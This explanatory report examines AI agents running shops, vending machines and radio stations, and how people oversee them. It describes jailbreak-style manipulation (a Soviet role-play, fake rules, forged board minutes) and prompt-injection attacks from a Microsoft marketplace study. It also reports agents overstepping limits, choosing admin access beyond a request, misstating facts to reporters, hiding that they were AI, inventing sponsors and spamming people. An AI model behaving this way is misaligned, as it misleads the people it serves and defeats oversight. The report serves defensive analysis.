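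People may still be able to tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest preference. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and were trading things they could do without.

Still, the finding matters to anyone who lets an agent buy inventory. The owner can't tell from the accounts whether a better negotiator would have paid less, so a shop can lose a few dollars on every order without anyone noticing. Andon Labs can find such losses in Vending-Bench 2 by comparing what different models pay for the same goods.

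### Paid freelance work

An agent that sells services also has to produce work that a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with a professional's work for the same brief. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Every model in the Vending-Bench 2 table is newer than those results, so they don't measure what agents can do now.

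### From the simulation to a real business

The simulated machine is an easy business to run. It costs $2 a day, while rent for the boutique in San Francisco is about $250 a day. An AI helper fills the machine on request, and there are no employees to schedule and no city office that can refuse a permit.

Real customers are also less predictable than a formula. According to Futurism, the agent in charge of the Wall Street Journal newsroom's vending machine ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In the simulation, GPT-4o's guess about the demand for a can of soda affects every score. This matters little when comparing two models, since both face the same guess, but it makes the dollar amounts useless for predicting what a real machine would earn.

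Andon Labs applies lessons from its simulations to its real businesses, and vice versa. It based the dishonest suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with office machines, and its founders told Observer that they would use what they learned from the boutique to improve their benchmarks. Other researchers have begun to build their own tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online shops, a cross-border seller and a supermarket, and adds one in which the agent operates vending machines at several sites. If the same models did well in all of these tests, that would be better evidence of general business skill than a high score in one company's simulation.

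The most direct test uses real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. The benchmark's page lists 15 businesses, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,740, and ten had sold nothing.

Ranking these businesses by profit favors agents that do little, and one that spent nothing would be in first place. Exhibit Volume, run by an OpenAI model, had no customers but had lost only $18. Santa Picked Up, run by an Anthropic model, had found four customers and lost $177. New businesses often lose money early, so the ranking will mean more if some of them last long enough to earn back what they spent.

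A vending machine in Vending-Bench 2 has passers-by from the first day, and the agent only has to stock products they want at prices they will pay. These new websites, like the online businesses that individuals gave to agents, had to attract visitors first.

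## What work do people still have to do?

AI agents make most of the routine decisions in the businesses described so far. People still sign the contracts, move the goods, approve the larger payments, call off bad deals and remind the agents of things the agents have forgotten. Better models alone won't remove the need for people to sign contracts and move goods, because a model has no legal standing and can't physically move anything. The amount of other work depends on how often the agents are wrong, so it may shrink as models improve.

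### Signatures and physical work

A person or company has to be the legal party to a lease, a bank account or an employment contract. Andon Labs signed the boutique's lease and formally employs its staff, and a person opened the accounts that Tally uses. An agent can still do much of the paperwork. Mona obtained the Stockholm café's permit for outdoor seating, although in San Francisco Andon Labs had to help Luna with permits, according to Business 2 Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal*. Most of these tasks take a few hours when the business opens, but the obligations last much longer, and Andon Labs owes three years of rent on the boutique regardless of its sales.

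People still have to do physical work every day. An agent can add a vending machine in another city with little extra effort, but someone there has to fill it. Anthropic thanks two employees who filled machines in their own offices. In the boutique, employees also talk to the customers. In a post in Luna's name, Andon Market admits that people are much better at this than the agent had expected.

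### Consent and rescue

The approval gate in Project Vend covered purchases, but some of Claudius's worst ideas in the second phase were promises and appointments.

When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it hadn't identified them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

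Another case arose while employees were voting on a name for the shop's "CEO" agent. Someone told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the job back from him.

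A few words were enough to stop the hiring and the illegal onion contract, but in both cases a colleague happened to be reading along. When an agent deals with customers by private e-mail, no colleague is there to notice. Stopping the onion contract also required someone who knew about a 1958 law on onion futures, and few shop owners do.

### What Luna said about its independence

Luna wrote a post 13 days after the boutique opened to answer sceptics who thought the shop was a stunt. The post says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and that there is no "team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". But NBC News reported that Andon Labs still approved significant purchases.

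Both accounts can be true. If Luna makes 40 decisions a day and a person approves one large purchase a week, Luna makes more than 99% of the decisions, but the person may control most of the money. The number of decisions an agent makes is a poor measure of its independence unless we also know how much depended on each one.

Luna also has limited information about how much help it gets. It can report the requests it sends to its overseers, such as those for physical work or new tools. But if an engineer restarts a server overnight or someone at Andon Labs pays a bill, the model's prompt may not include any record of it. The post is therefore weak evidence of how much work people do, though it is useful for learning what Luna requests.

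A commenter also asked whether Luna could fire its employees. The post says "technically yes", but that Luna would first try to work with the person. The question came up in practice less than four months later.

### The first dismissal

On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced on X that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Reports that draw on the shop's logs describe a longer process in which people prompted the AI several times. Some details below come from TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder. The summary gives the wrong year for the shop's opening and may contain other errors.

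1. Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. According to TechFeed, it set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when working alone. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports, but formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.
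3. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to look at the employee's attendance again.
4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. A human manager told Luna about earlier offline conversations with the employee and asked whether the employee was still a good fit.
6. Luna recommended parting ways.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

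The manager's message in step 5 makes it hard to say who decided. It gave Luna new information about earlier warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Under the handbook, continued lateness after a warning leads to dismissal, so Luna had a good reason to change its recommendation. But the manager's question about fit also suggested an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may have been too ready to give it.

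Andon Labs could test whether Luna recommended dismissal because of the news about the earlier conversations or because of the manager's question about fit. It could give copies of Luna the same records, then give some only the news and others only the question. If the question alone led to a recommendation to dismiss, the manager had done much of the deciding. A single dismissal can't establish Andon Labs' claim that most models would have done the same as Claude Opus 4.8, the model Luna was using.

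Lukas Petersson, the co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, so the case doesn't show that an AI manager is more ruthless. He is probably right about the timing. The boutique had been open for about four months, so at least three of the 17 late arrivals must have fallen within some 30-day period. Unless Luna had excused most of them, it should have issued a formal warning under its own rule long before August. But an agent that enforces its rules only when someone prompts it will be about as strict as the person prompting it.

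Ordinary software could have sent this reminder instead of a person, by counting late arrivals over the past 30 days and messaging Luna whenever an employee reached three. People would then have to check the software and judge the cases it raised. Andon Labs says it would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. A review like this one may or may not be enough under employment law.

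### Can one agent supervise another?

A second AI would be the cheapest supervisor for an AI manager. Anthropic tried this in Project Vend, where a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash supervised Claudius, the AI manager. Seymour Cash decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval.

| Measure | Change after the "CEO" arrived |
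| --- | --- |
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Items given away | cut in half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |

The rise in refunds may have outweighed the savings from fewer discounts, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10 each month gives up $300. If it cut the discounts to 20 but tripled the refunds, it would give up $340. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, and some of the extra refunds may reflect more sales. Still, it thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the "CEO".

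Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic had installed Seymour Cash as "CEO" partly because Claudius gave too much away, so some of the approved requests were probably undeserved.

Both agents ran on the same model, which limits how many of Claudius's missed mistakes a supervisor can catch. Suppose Claudius makes 100 bad decisions and notices 80 of them itself. A supervisor that also notices 80% of mistakes and has unrelated weaknesses would catch 16 of the other 20. But if the model can't recognise those 20 as mistakes, a second copy will miss them all, even if it catches 80% of mistakes overall.

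The onion contract was a mistake of this kind. Claudius saw nothing wrong with it, and Seymour Cash called the price guarantee "Brilliant" and proposed the same arrangement for other goods. Both had learned the same facts from the same training and had the same inclination to say yes. A supervisor that relies on the other agent's reports also misses whatever those reports leave out.

The two agents could even make each other's behavior worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Each agent's message became part of the other's prompt, so a change of tone could build up much as the catchphrases did on Andon FM. Firmer instructions eventually solved this problem.

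An automated supervisor can do much better with a narrower job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each of the coding agent's actions. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked the action.

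In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so readers also need to know how often this one blocks safe commands. The nearest figure Anthropic gives is that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one block, but it doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistaken. Deleting a database is also easier to recognise as dangerous than setting a bad price. A shop could use a similar check for a few clear rules, such as no sales below cost and no job offers, but whether a customer deserves a refund is much harder to reduce to a rule.

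### When an approval gate pays

Human approval costs time, and most of the actions a person checks will be fine. A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a check

Having a person check every order can cost more than the errors it prevents. In an invented example, a reviewer earning $25 an hour spends six minutes on each order, so each check costs $2.50. The agent gets 1% of orders wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Checking 1,000 orders therefore costs $2,500 and catches eight of the ten bad ones. Review saves money only if an error costs more than $312.50, the amount spent for each one caught.

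Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Review pays when an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | $312.50 |
| 5% | 80% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | 80% | $3,125 |
| 1% | 20% | $1,250 |

Very few mistakes with a bag of candy could cost $312.50, so reviewing each of Claudius's purchases would have been hard to justify as a way of saving money, although Anthropic also wanted to keep its experiment under control. As agents make fewer mistakes, the threshold for review rises, and owners have less reason to check small orders.

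The size of an order is an unreliable guide to how much harm a mistake could do. The onion contract was for $260 (400 pounds at $0.65 a pound), so a rule requiring human approval for orders above $312.50 would have let it through, even though the contract would have broken federal law. An owner therefore also needs to require approval for certain kinds of action, such as contracts, hiring and dismissals, whatever the amount.

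A check takes a person's time and also delays the action being checked. If a café's bread order waits for the owner to wake up, it can miss the bakery's deadline. Reviewing several actions together, as Nat Eliason does with Felix's daily plan, takes less time per action.

### Do people keep checking?

The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps catching 80% of the errors. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers keep this up comes from software development, where programmers review agents' work all day.

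Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they had good reason to step in less.

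People also seem to supervise agents less when the work is harder. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The study measured how often people were involved, not how many mistakes they missed, so it can't show whether they supervised too little.

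*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on the code fell by 22%.

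These reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The changes submitted by agents didn't get smaller either, so easier work is an unlikely explanation.

The agents may have improved, though. Developers updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They consider reflexive approval more likely than justified trust because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

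A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found little sign of fading attention in the wording of reviews. Half of the comments were 11 words or shorter, and different reviewers cared about different things. The rise in approvals was small, about a quarter of the usual variation between reviewers. An owner probably couldn't tell from a reviewer's comments that they had stopped reading carefully.

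Anthropic's post on auto mode reports the most direct test, because the researchers knew which action was wrong. They hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it measured. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well at any point in a session.

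Anthropic published these results to explain why it was switching customers to the classifier, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes couldn't hurt them, and someone spending their own money would probably look more closely. But an owner who has to approve every order might reach 50 requests within days.

In the earlier example, a catch rate of 13.6% raises the threshold from $312.50 to about $1,840, and a rate of 5% raises it to $5,000. But an inattentive reviewer also spends less time on each request. Someone who clicks "approve" after five seconds costs about 3.5 cents, so the gate might still pay for itself. The danger is that the owner thinks the gate stops most mistakes when, at a 13.6% catch rate, it lets through about 86 out of 100.

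How an agent asks for approval may matter too. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Part of the gap is surely because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does. Even so, a shop owner may pay more attention to one buying plan a week than to 50 separate orders.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when one person approves a long run of changes. A business with a single owner can't rotate reviewers, but it could copy Anthropic's test by having the harness occasionally insert a fake bad order that can't go through. After a few months, the owner would know roughly how many of the fake orders they catch.

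Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction and doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from less friction, but its experiment supports the claim about safety. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

### Spending caps, logs and stop switches

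A spending cap works as well on the thousandth order as on the first. A prepaid card like Tally's limits the total loss, but with a cap that renews, the possible loss also depends on how soon someone notices the problem. If the cap is $50 a day, an owner who checks the account once a week could lose $350 before finding it.

A spending cap has to be low enough to stop unwanted purchases. Luna's limit of about $100,000 did not stop the agent from buying 1,000 toilet seat covers. A limit on each order would catch more, but an agent can stay under it by placing several smaller orders, so the owner also needs a daily limit. A cap on a card doesn't cover promises to customers or job offers. In E-Commerce Times' *How SMBs Can Keep AI Website Agents Under Control* (2026), the founders of Flashcloud, a web-hosting company, advise small businesses to limit what agents can access and publish as well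 as what they can buy. This is a vendor's recommendation rather than a test of what works, but it covers actions that a spending cap misses.

Logs let people find mistakes afterwards. Without the boutique's logs, outsiders would know only that an AI had fired someone, not that it had first recommended a warning. The harness should write the logs, because an agent's own notes can be wrong, as Claudius's and Tally's were. A person still has to read the logs, but can do so when convenient. Checking later works better for mistakes the owner can reverse, such as a wrong price on the website, than for a dismissal.

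A stop switch should work without the model's cooperation, unlike Tally's STOP file. It also helps if the switch can trigger without anyone watching. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A shop's harness could similarly suspend purchases after several refunds in a day or a sudden drop in the bank balance.

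Stopping the agent doesn't cancel orders it has already placed, and can leave the business unable to trade. In June, according to The Next Web, two members of the digital psychiatry division at the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. An employee was there but had no authority to take payment in any form. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging e-mails with Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

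## How do customers and strangers take advantage of these agents?

Customers have taken advantage of AI shopkeepers mainly by talking to them. They have haggled until the agent gave in, made up company rules and forged board minutes. Sellers can also hide instructions in the product descriptions and e-mails that an agent reads when it buys. Newer models resist the crudest tricks, but one model that resisted them in a simulated market accepted the forged minutes in a real office.

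### Why a business agent is exposed

A shop has to read messages from strangers, because any of them may be a customer. If a stranger says that everything is now free, a human clerk can phone the boss to check, but an agent has only the text of its prompt to go by unless the operator has given it a way to verify the claim.

The model's training to be helpful makes it harder for the agent to resist people who take advantage of it. Anthropic compares Claudius's approach to business with that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Customers can also make many requests at once. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that the vending agent is very good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

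A customer can easily try again after a refusal. If an agent turns down 99% of unreasonable requests, someone who makes 140 of them has about a 76% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰). For that chance to fall below 5%, the agent would have to grant no more than about one request in 2,700. The real chance may be higher, because a customer learns from each refusal and can change the approach.

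### Persuasion

Anthropic's employees got their discounts in Project Vend without impersonating anyone. In the second phase, better instructions made Claudius less generous, and the employees turned to other tactics. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which they could have resold at a profit. Others convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, which did no damage but meant that one customer had changed how the agent dealt with everyone else.

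Without any deception, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the $0.50 to $0.80 range it had found at a wholesaler. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the engineer and the shop would settle the difference between the January price and the agreed price in cash. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if the January price were $0.80, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if it were $0.50.

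The shop would have earned nothing for taking this risk. Customers also have the most reason to propose such a deal when they expect the price to rise, so the shop would probably lose money on average. Neither agent raised this problem, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal only because another employee objected that it was illegal.

Customers had to work harder to persuade the agent in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a vending machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), reprinted by To Vima, describes the test. The machine, a cabinet with a fridge bolted to its side, had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it herself and recorded what was inside.

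Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. After they exchanged more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" that was supposed to last one day.

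### False authority

A customer can also claim to speak for someone the agent has to obey. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was violating a company rule, which was fake, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that the agent stop charging for goods, and it set every price on the machine to zero. Claudius controlled the prices for the whole newsroom, so giving in to one customer made the goods free for everyone, while a clerk who gave in might lose only one sale.

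Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of the PlayStation 5, the fish and the wine, and gave them all away. Someone had persuaded it to buy the console for "marketing purposes". It also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

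After a week, Anthropic switched the machine to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then gave it a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose alongside profit, whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, naming people from the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales.

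Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash. The two agents discussed it, the "CEO" accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its context window had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. That could explain why it gave in after 140 messages about the Soviet Union. It is a weaker explanation for how Claudius responded to the forged minutes, since an agent with an empty context window would have been just as unable to check whether the board existed. Andon Labs could test this by giving the same documents to a fresh copy of the agent.

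The disputed vote in Project Vend, after which Claudius declared an employee chief executive, was a harder case. Claudius could tell from Slack which employee was writing, but not whether the colleagues that employee spoke for had really voted.

### Listeners who direct the broadcast

Andon Labs publicised the Andon FM stations in May 2026, which exposed them to strangers, and later let listeners phone in. In one incident that Shimabukuro recounts from Andon Labs' July update, someone paid Grok's station one dollar, and the agent treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times.

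Listeners also coaxed Gemini into changing languages and, once, into broadcasting a Nazi marching song, for which the agent later apologised. Shimabukuro's article is AI-assisted, so the exact count of 131 is less certain than one taken directly from the station's logs.

Playing what listeners ask for is part of a radio station's job, so refusing every request would be a poor solution. The agent has to recognise when a particular song is unacceptable, possibly from a title in another language. The one-dollar sponsor is an easier problem, because the harness could record what each sponsor has paid for and stop the mentions when that runs out.

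### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an outsider puts an instruction in material that an agent reads for information. For example, an agent might read a wholesaler's web page to find the price of soda. If the page also contains a sentence telling AI agents to order only from this wholesaler, that sentence enters the agent's prompt along with the price. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent, and a person looking at the page might never notice the text.

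Instructions placed on a web page can influence an agent because the model receives them in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. Developers mark which parts come from the operator and train models to give those parts priority, but this learned behavior can fail. An ordinary program that copies only the number in the price field can pick up a false price, but it can't follow instructions written elsewhere on the page.

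When outsiders use persuasion or false authority, the agent usually still makes a decision, even if it's a bad one. A successful prompt injection can bypass that decision because the agent mistakes the outsider's text for its own instructions. In practice, the two kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart. Long's PDF was a document for the agent to read, but it relied on a false claim about who owned the business, which a human manager might also have believed.

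### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks in a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. For example, a customer's agent might be asked to order a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches for restaurants, asks their agents questions, receives offers and pays for one. The smaller version of the market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

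They scored each purchase by how much it was worth to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, an agent that pays $11 at a suitable restaurant scores $22 − $11 = $11. If it pays $11 at a restaurant without live music, it scores −$11.

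In the manipulation tests, dishonest restaurants advertised fake awards, made up customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection. The basic version disguised a command to choose the restaurant as a system instruction, and the strong version imitated an emergency warning about named competitors.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, according to DIGIT. InfoQ (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strong prompt injection. Prompt injection made GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, send all payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two smaller models.

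The agents attacked here were buyers, but a shop's agent also buys when it orders stock. A shop that ran on one of the three weakest models could send all its orders to whichever supplier cheated, even if its customers were honest.

A supplier may be able to win a sale without cheating, simply by replying first. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the researchers increased the list from three businesses to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

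Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept one of their early offers. Sonnet 4 resisted every deliberate attack, but its results fell the most with long lists, so an agent that is hard to trick can still be a bad buyer. The harness could reduce the advantage of replying quickly by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together.

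### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models resist fixed attacks better. In a later post, Microsoft described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "nearly immune" to the marketplace prompt injections that had worked on GPT-4o. But Claudius was running on Sonnet 4.5 when it accepted Long's forged minutes.

Both results are plausible. A dishonest restaurant in the simulation used a prepared text, and a model can learn to recognise fake emergencies in a restaurant description. But Long could study how Claudius responded and return with something better. Her forgery also appealed to a principle that a good agent should follow, respecting the decisions of the company's owners. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team of stress testers, said the newsroom model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. A customer's Claude agent might therefore have resisted longer.

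People can also manipulate an agent through other agents connected to it. In the same post, Microsoft reports that even GPT-5 struggled in networks of agents, where single malicious messages spread. Similarly, the forged minutes reached Seymour Cash through Claudius.

These results cover models from 2025. Models from 2026 score much higher on Vending-Bench 2, which suggests that they handle its dishonest suppliers better. But the score also depends on every other part of running the machine, and the simulation has no customers like the reporters who spent three weeks trying to get free snacks in the newsroom test. Repeating that test with a current model would be much more informative.

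### Which defences have people tried?

Anthropic added no new guardrails against manipulation for Project Vend's second phase, although some of the agent's business tools offered protection. The results are therefore much better evidence of how easily people can exploit a lightly defended agent than of what a well-defended one could withstand.

| Defence | What it should prevent | Evidence so far |
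| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment before ordering | Customers who order goods and don't pay | Anthropic used it but published no separate result |
| Fixed lowest price | Unwise discounts and giveaways | Anthropic tried it only as an instruction to the agents |
| Identity checks outside the conversation | Fake rules, votes and board decisions | Neither Anthropic nor Stern describes a test |
| Separate agents for reading and spending | Forged documents and prompt injection | A weak version failed in the newsroom |

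Claudius's payment links collect money in advance, which protects the shop from customers who change their minds about an unusual item. They don't stop it from selling too low, since a customer who has talked a $50 cube down to $5 will still pay the $5 in advance.

A fixed lowest price would address that problem, but it matters where the operator puts the rule. Seymour Cash's 50% rule required the shop to charge at least twice what it had paid for each item. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop's branded hats still lost 50% per unit. Some of the hats may have been on sale before the rule existed. Either way, an instruction like this works only if the model follows it, and in the newsroom the "CEO" agent itself approved the free goods.

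Checkout software could enforce the same rule by rejecting any price below the limit, whatever the model writes. This would have blocked all the free snacks in the newsroom. The check would also have to cover refunds and store credit, which Seymour Cash granted more freely as discounts fell. A shop sometimes needs to sell old stock below cost, but a person could approve those sales.

The harness could check identity outside the conversation by keeping a list of the accounts that may change the shop's rules. It would label a new policy from anyone else as a request. Neither Barry's compliance rule nor Long's board minutes would then have changed any prices, however convincing they were. A disputed vote needs a different check. Claudius had a tool for making online forms during the second phase, and counting form responses would have been safer than relying on one employee's report, as long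 as each person could vote only once.

Separating the agent that reads messages from the one that spends money is the most promising defence against prompt injection, but the newsroom test shows how it can fail. Claudius read the forged minutes, and Seymour Cash could reject the change. Because the two communicated in free text, Claudius passed the false story on to Seymour Cash.

A stricter design would let the reading agent send only a few fixed fields, such as the product, quantity, price and supplier. The spending agent, or ordinary software, would compare these with the budget and a list of permitted goods without seeing the customer's argument. A manipulated reading agent could still request the wrong brand of soda or too much of it. But a request for a PlayStation 5 would fail because game consoles would not be on the list, and the reading agent would have no way to justify the purchase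 as marketing.

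## What harm have these agents done to other people?

AI agents have misled job applicants, sent hundreds of unwanted e-mails and published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer. Most of the documented harm is minor, such as wasted time and false information, though the attack publicly damaged the programmer's reputation. Agents behaved worse in simulated shops, where they withheld refunds, lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but no real person lost money.

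### Luna and the people it dealt with

Andon Labs told Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco boutique, to make a profit. According to The Next Web, Luna advertised jobs at the shop on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and it did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

An applicant would probably want to know that Luna is software before leaving another job to work for it. The people it hired were bound to find out soon, but someone it turned down after a ten-minute call might never learn that software had made the decision.

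Andon Labs was in a good position to notice the problem. Its founders wrote in April that they were running the shop "while monitoring every interaction", Observer reports. But reading a transcript after a call doesn't help the person who was on the phone, and the staff's guaranteed pay doesn't protect applicants. Whatever the law requires, the harness could play a fixed disclosure at the start of each call, so that disclosure wouldn't depend on the model.

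Luna also made false statements to NBC News. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions false claims about signing leases and ordering products. Andon Labs had signed the boutique's lease. Luna had little to gain from claiming otherwise, so the model most likely produced a plausible answer because a reporter's question called for a specific one. NBC reported the claims as false, which limited the damage.

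The same entry records that Luna monitored the shop's employees. It lists recognition or object detection among the system's tasks, which suggests that Luna was looking at camera images. Many shops have cameras, but a human owner rarely has time to watch all the footage, while an agent could review all of it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes the case as an incident, meaning harm has already happened, and counts the surveillance as a direct harm to workers' rights. But an AI model wrote that assessment, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The entry doesn't include what Luna recorded or how it used the information, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring went beyond what a strict human manager might do.

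### Sponsors that didn't exist

Grok's station on Andon FM announced made-up sponsors from xAI and the cryptocurrency business. The agent was probably imitating ordinary radio, where presenters often mention sponsors. The station's profit goal explains little, because made-up sponsors bring in no money.

The claim about xAI was easy to believe because xAI makes the Grok models. Such a claim ties a company's name to whatever the station broadcasts next, and real advertisers may be reluctant to buy airtime on a station that gives it away to fictitious ones. Very few people were listening before May 2026, so the damage was probably negligible.

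Andon Labs did not check each announcement before the stations broadcast it. It could stop most false sponsorships by having the harness hold back any sponsorship announcement with no payment on file. The same payment records would have limited the one-dollar sponsor's mentions.

### Unwanted e-mails from AI Village

The agents in AI Village caused more annoyance while trying to do good. In autumn 2025, their goals included reducing poverty. Over two weeks, four Claude models sent about 300 e-mails to charities and game journalists, according to a post by the project quoted in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025). Most of the messages contained errors or invented claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so probably fewer than 150 e-mails reached anyone.

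Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, did not tell the agents to stop. On Christmas Day it gave them a new goal, "Do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers.

One agent e-mailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found his e-mail address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. This displays the author's e-mail address in full. The agent sent the note within six minutes of reporting that it had the address. In the previous half hour, it had also written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other widely used languages.

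The agent looked for Gmail's notice that the e-mail had been sent, then confirmed that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It had no similar step for checking whether Pike would want the e-mail.

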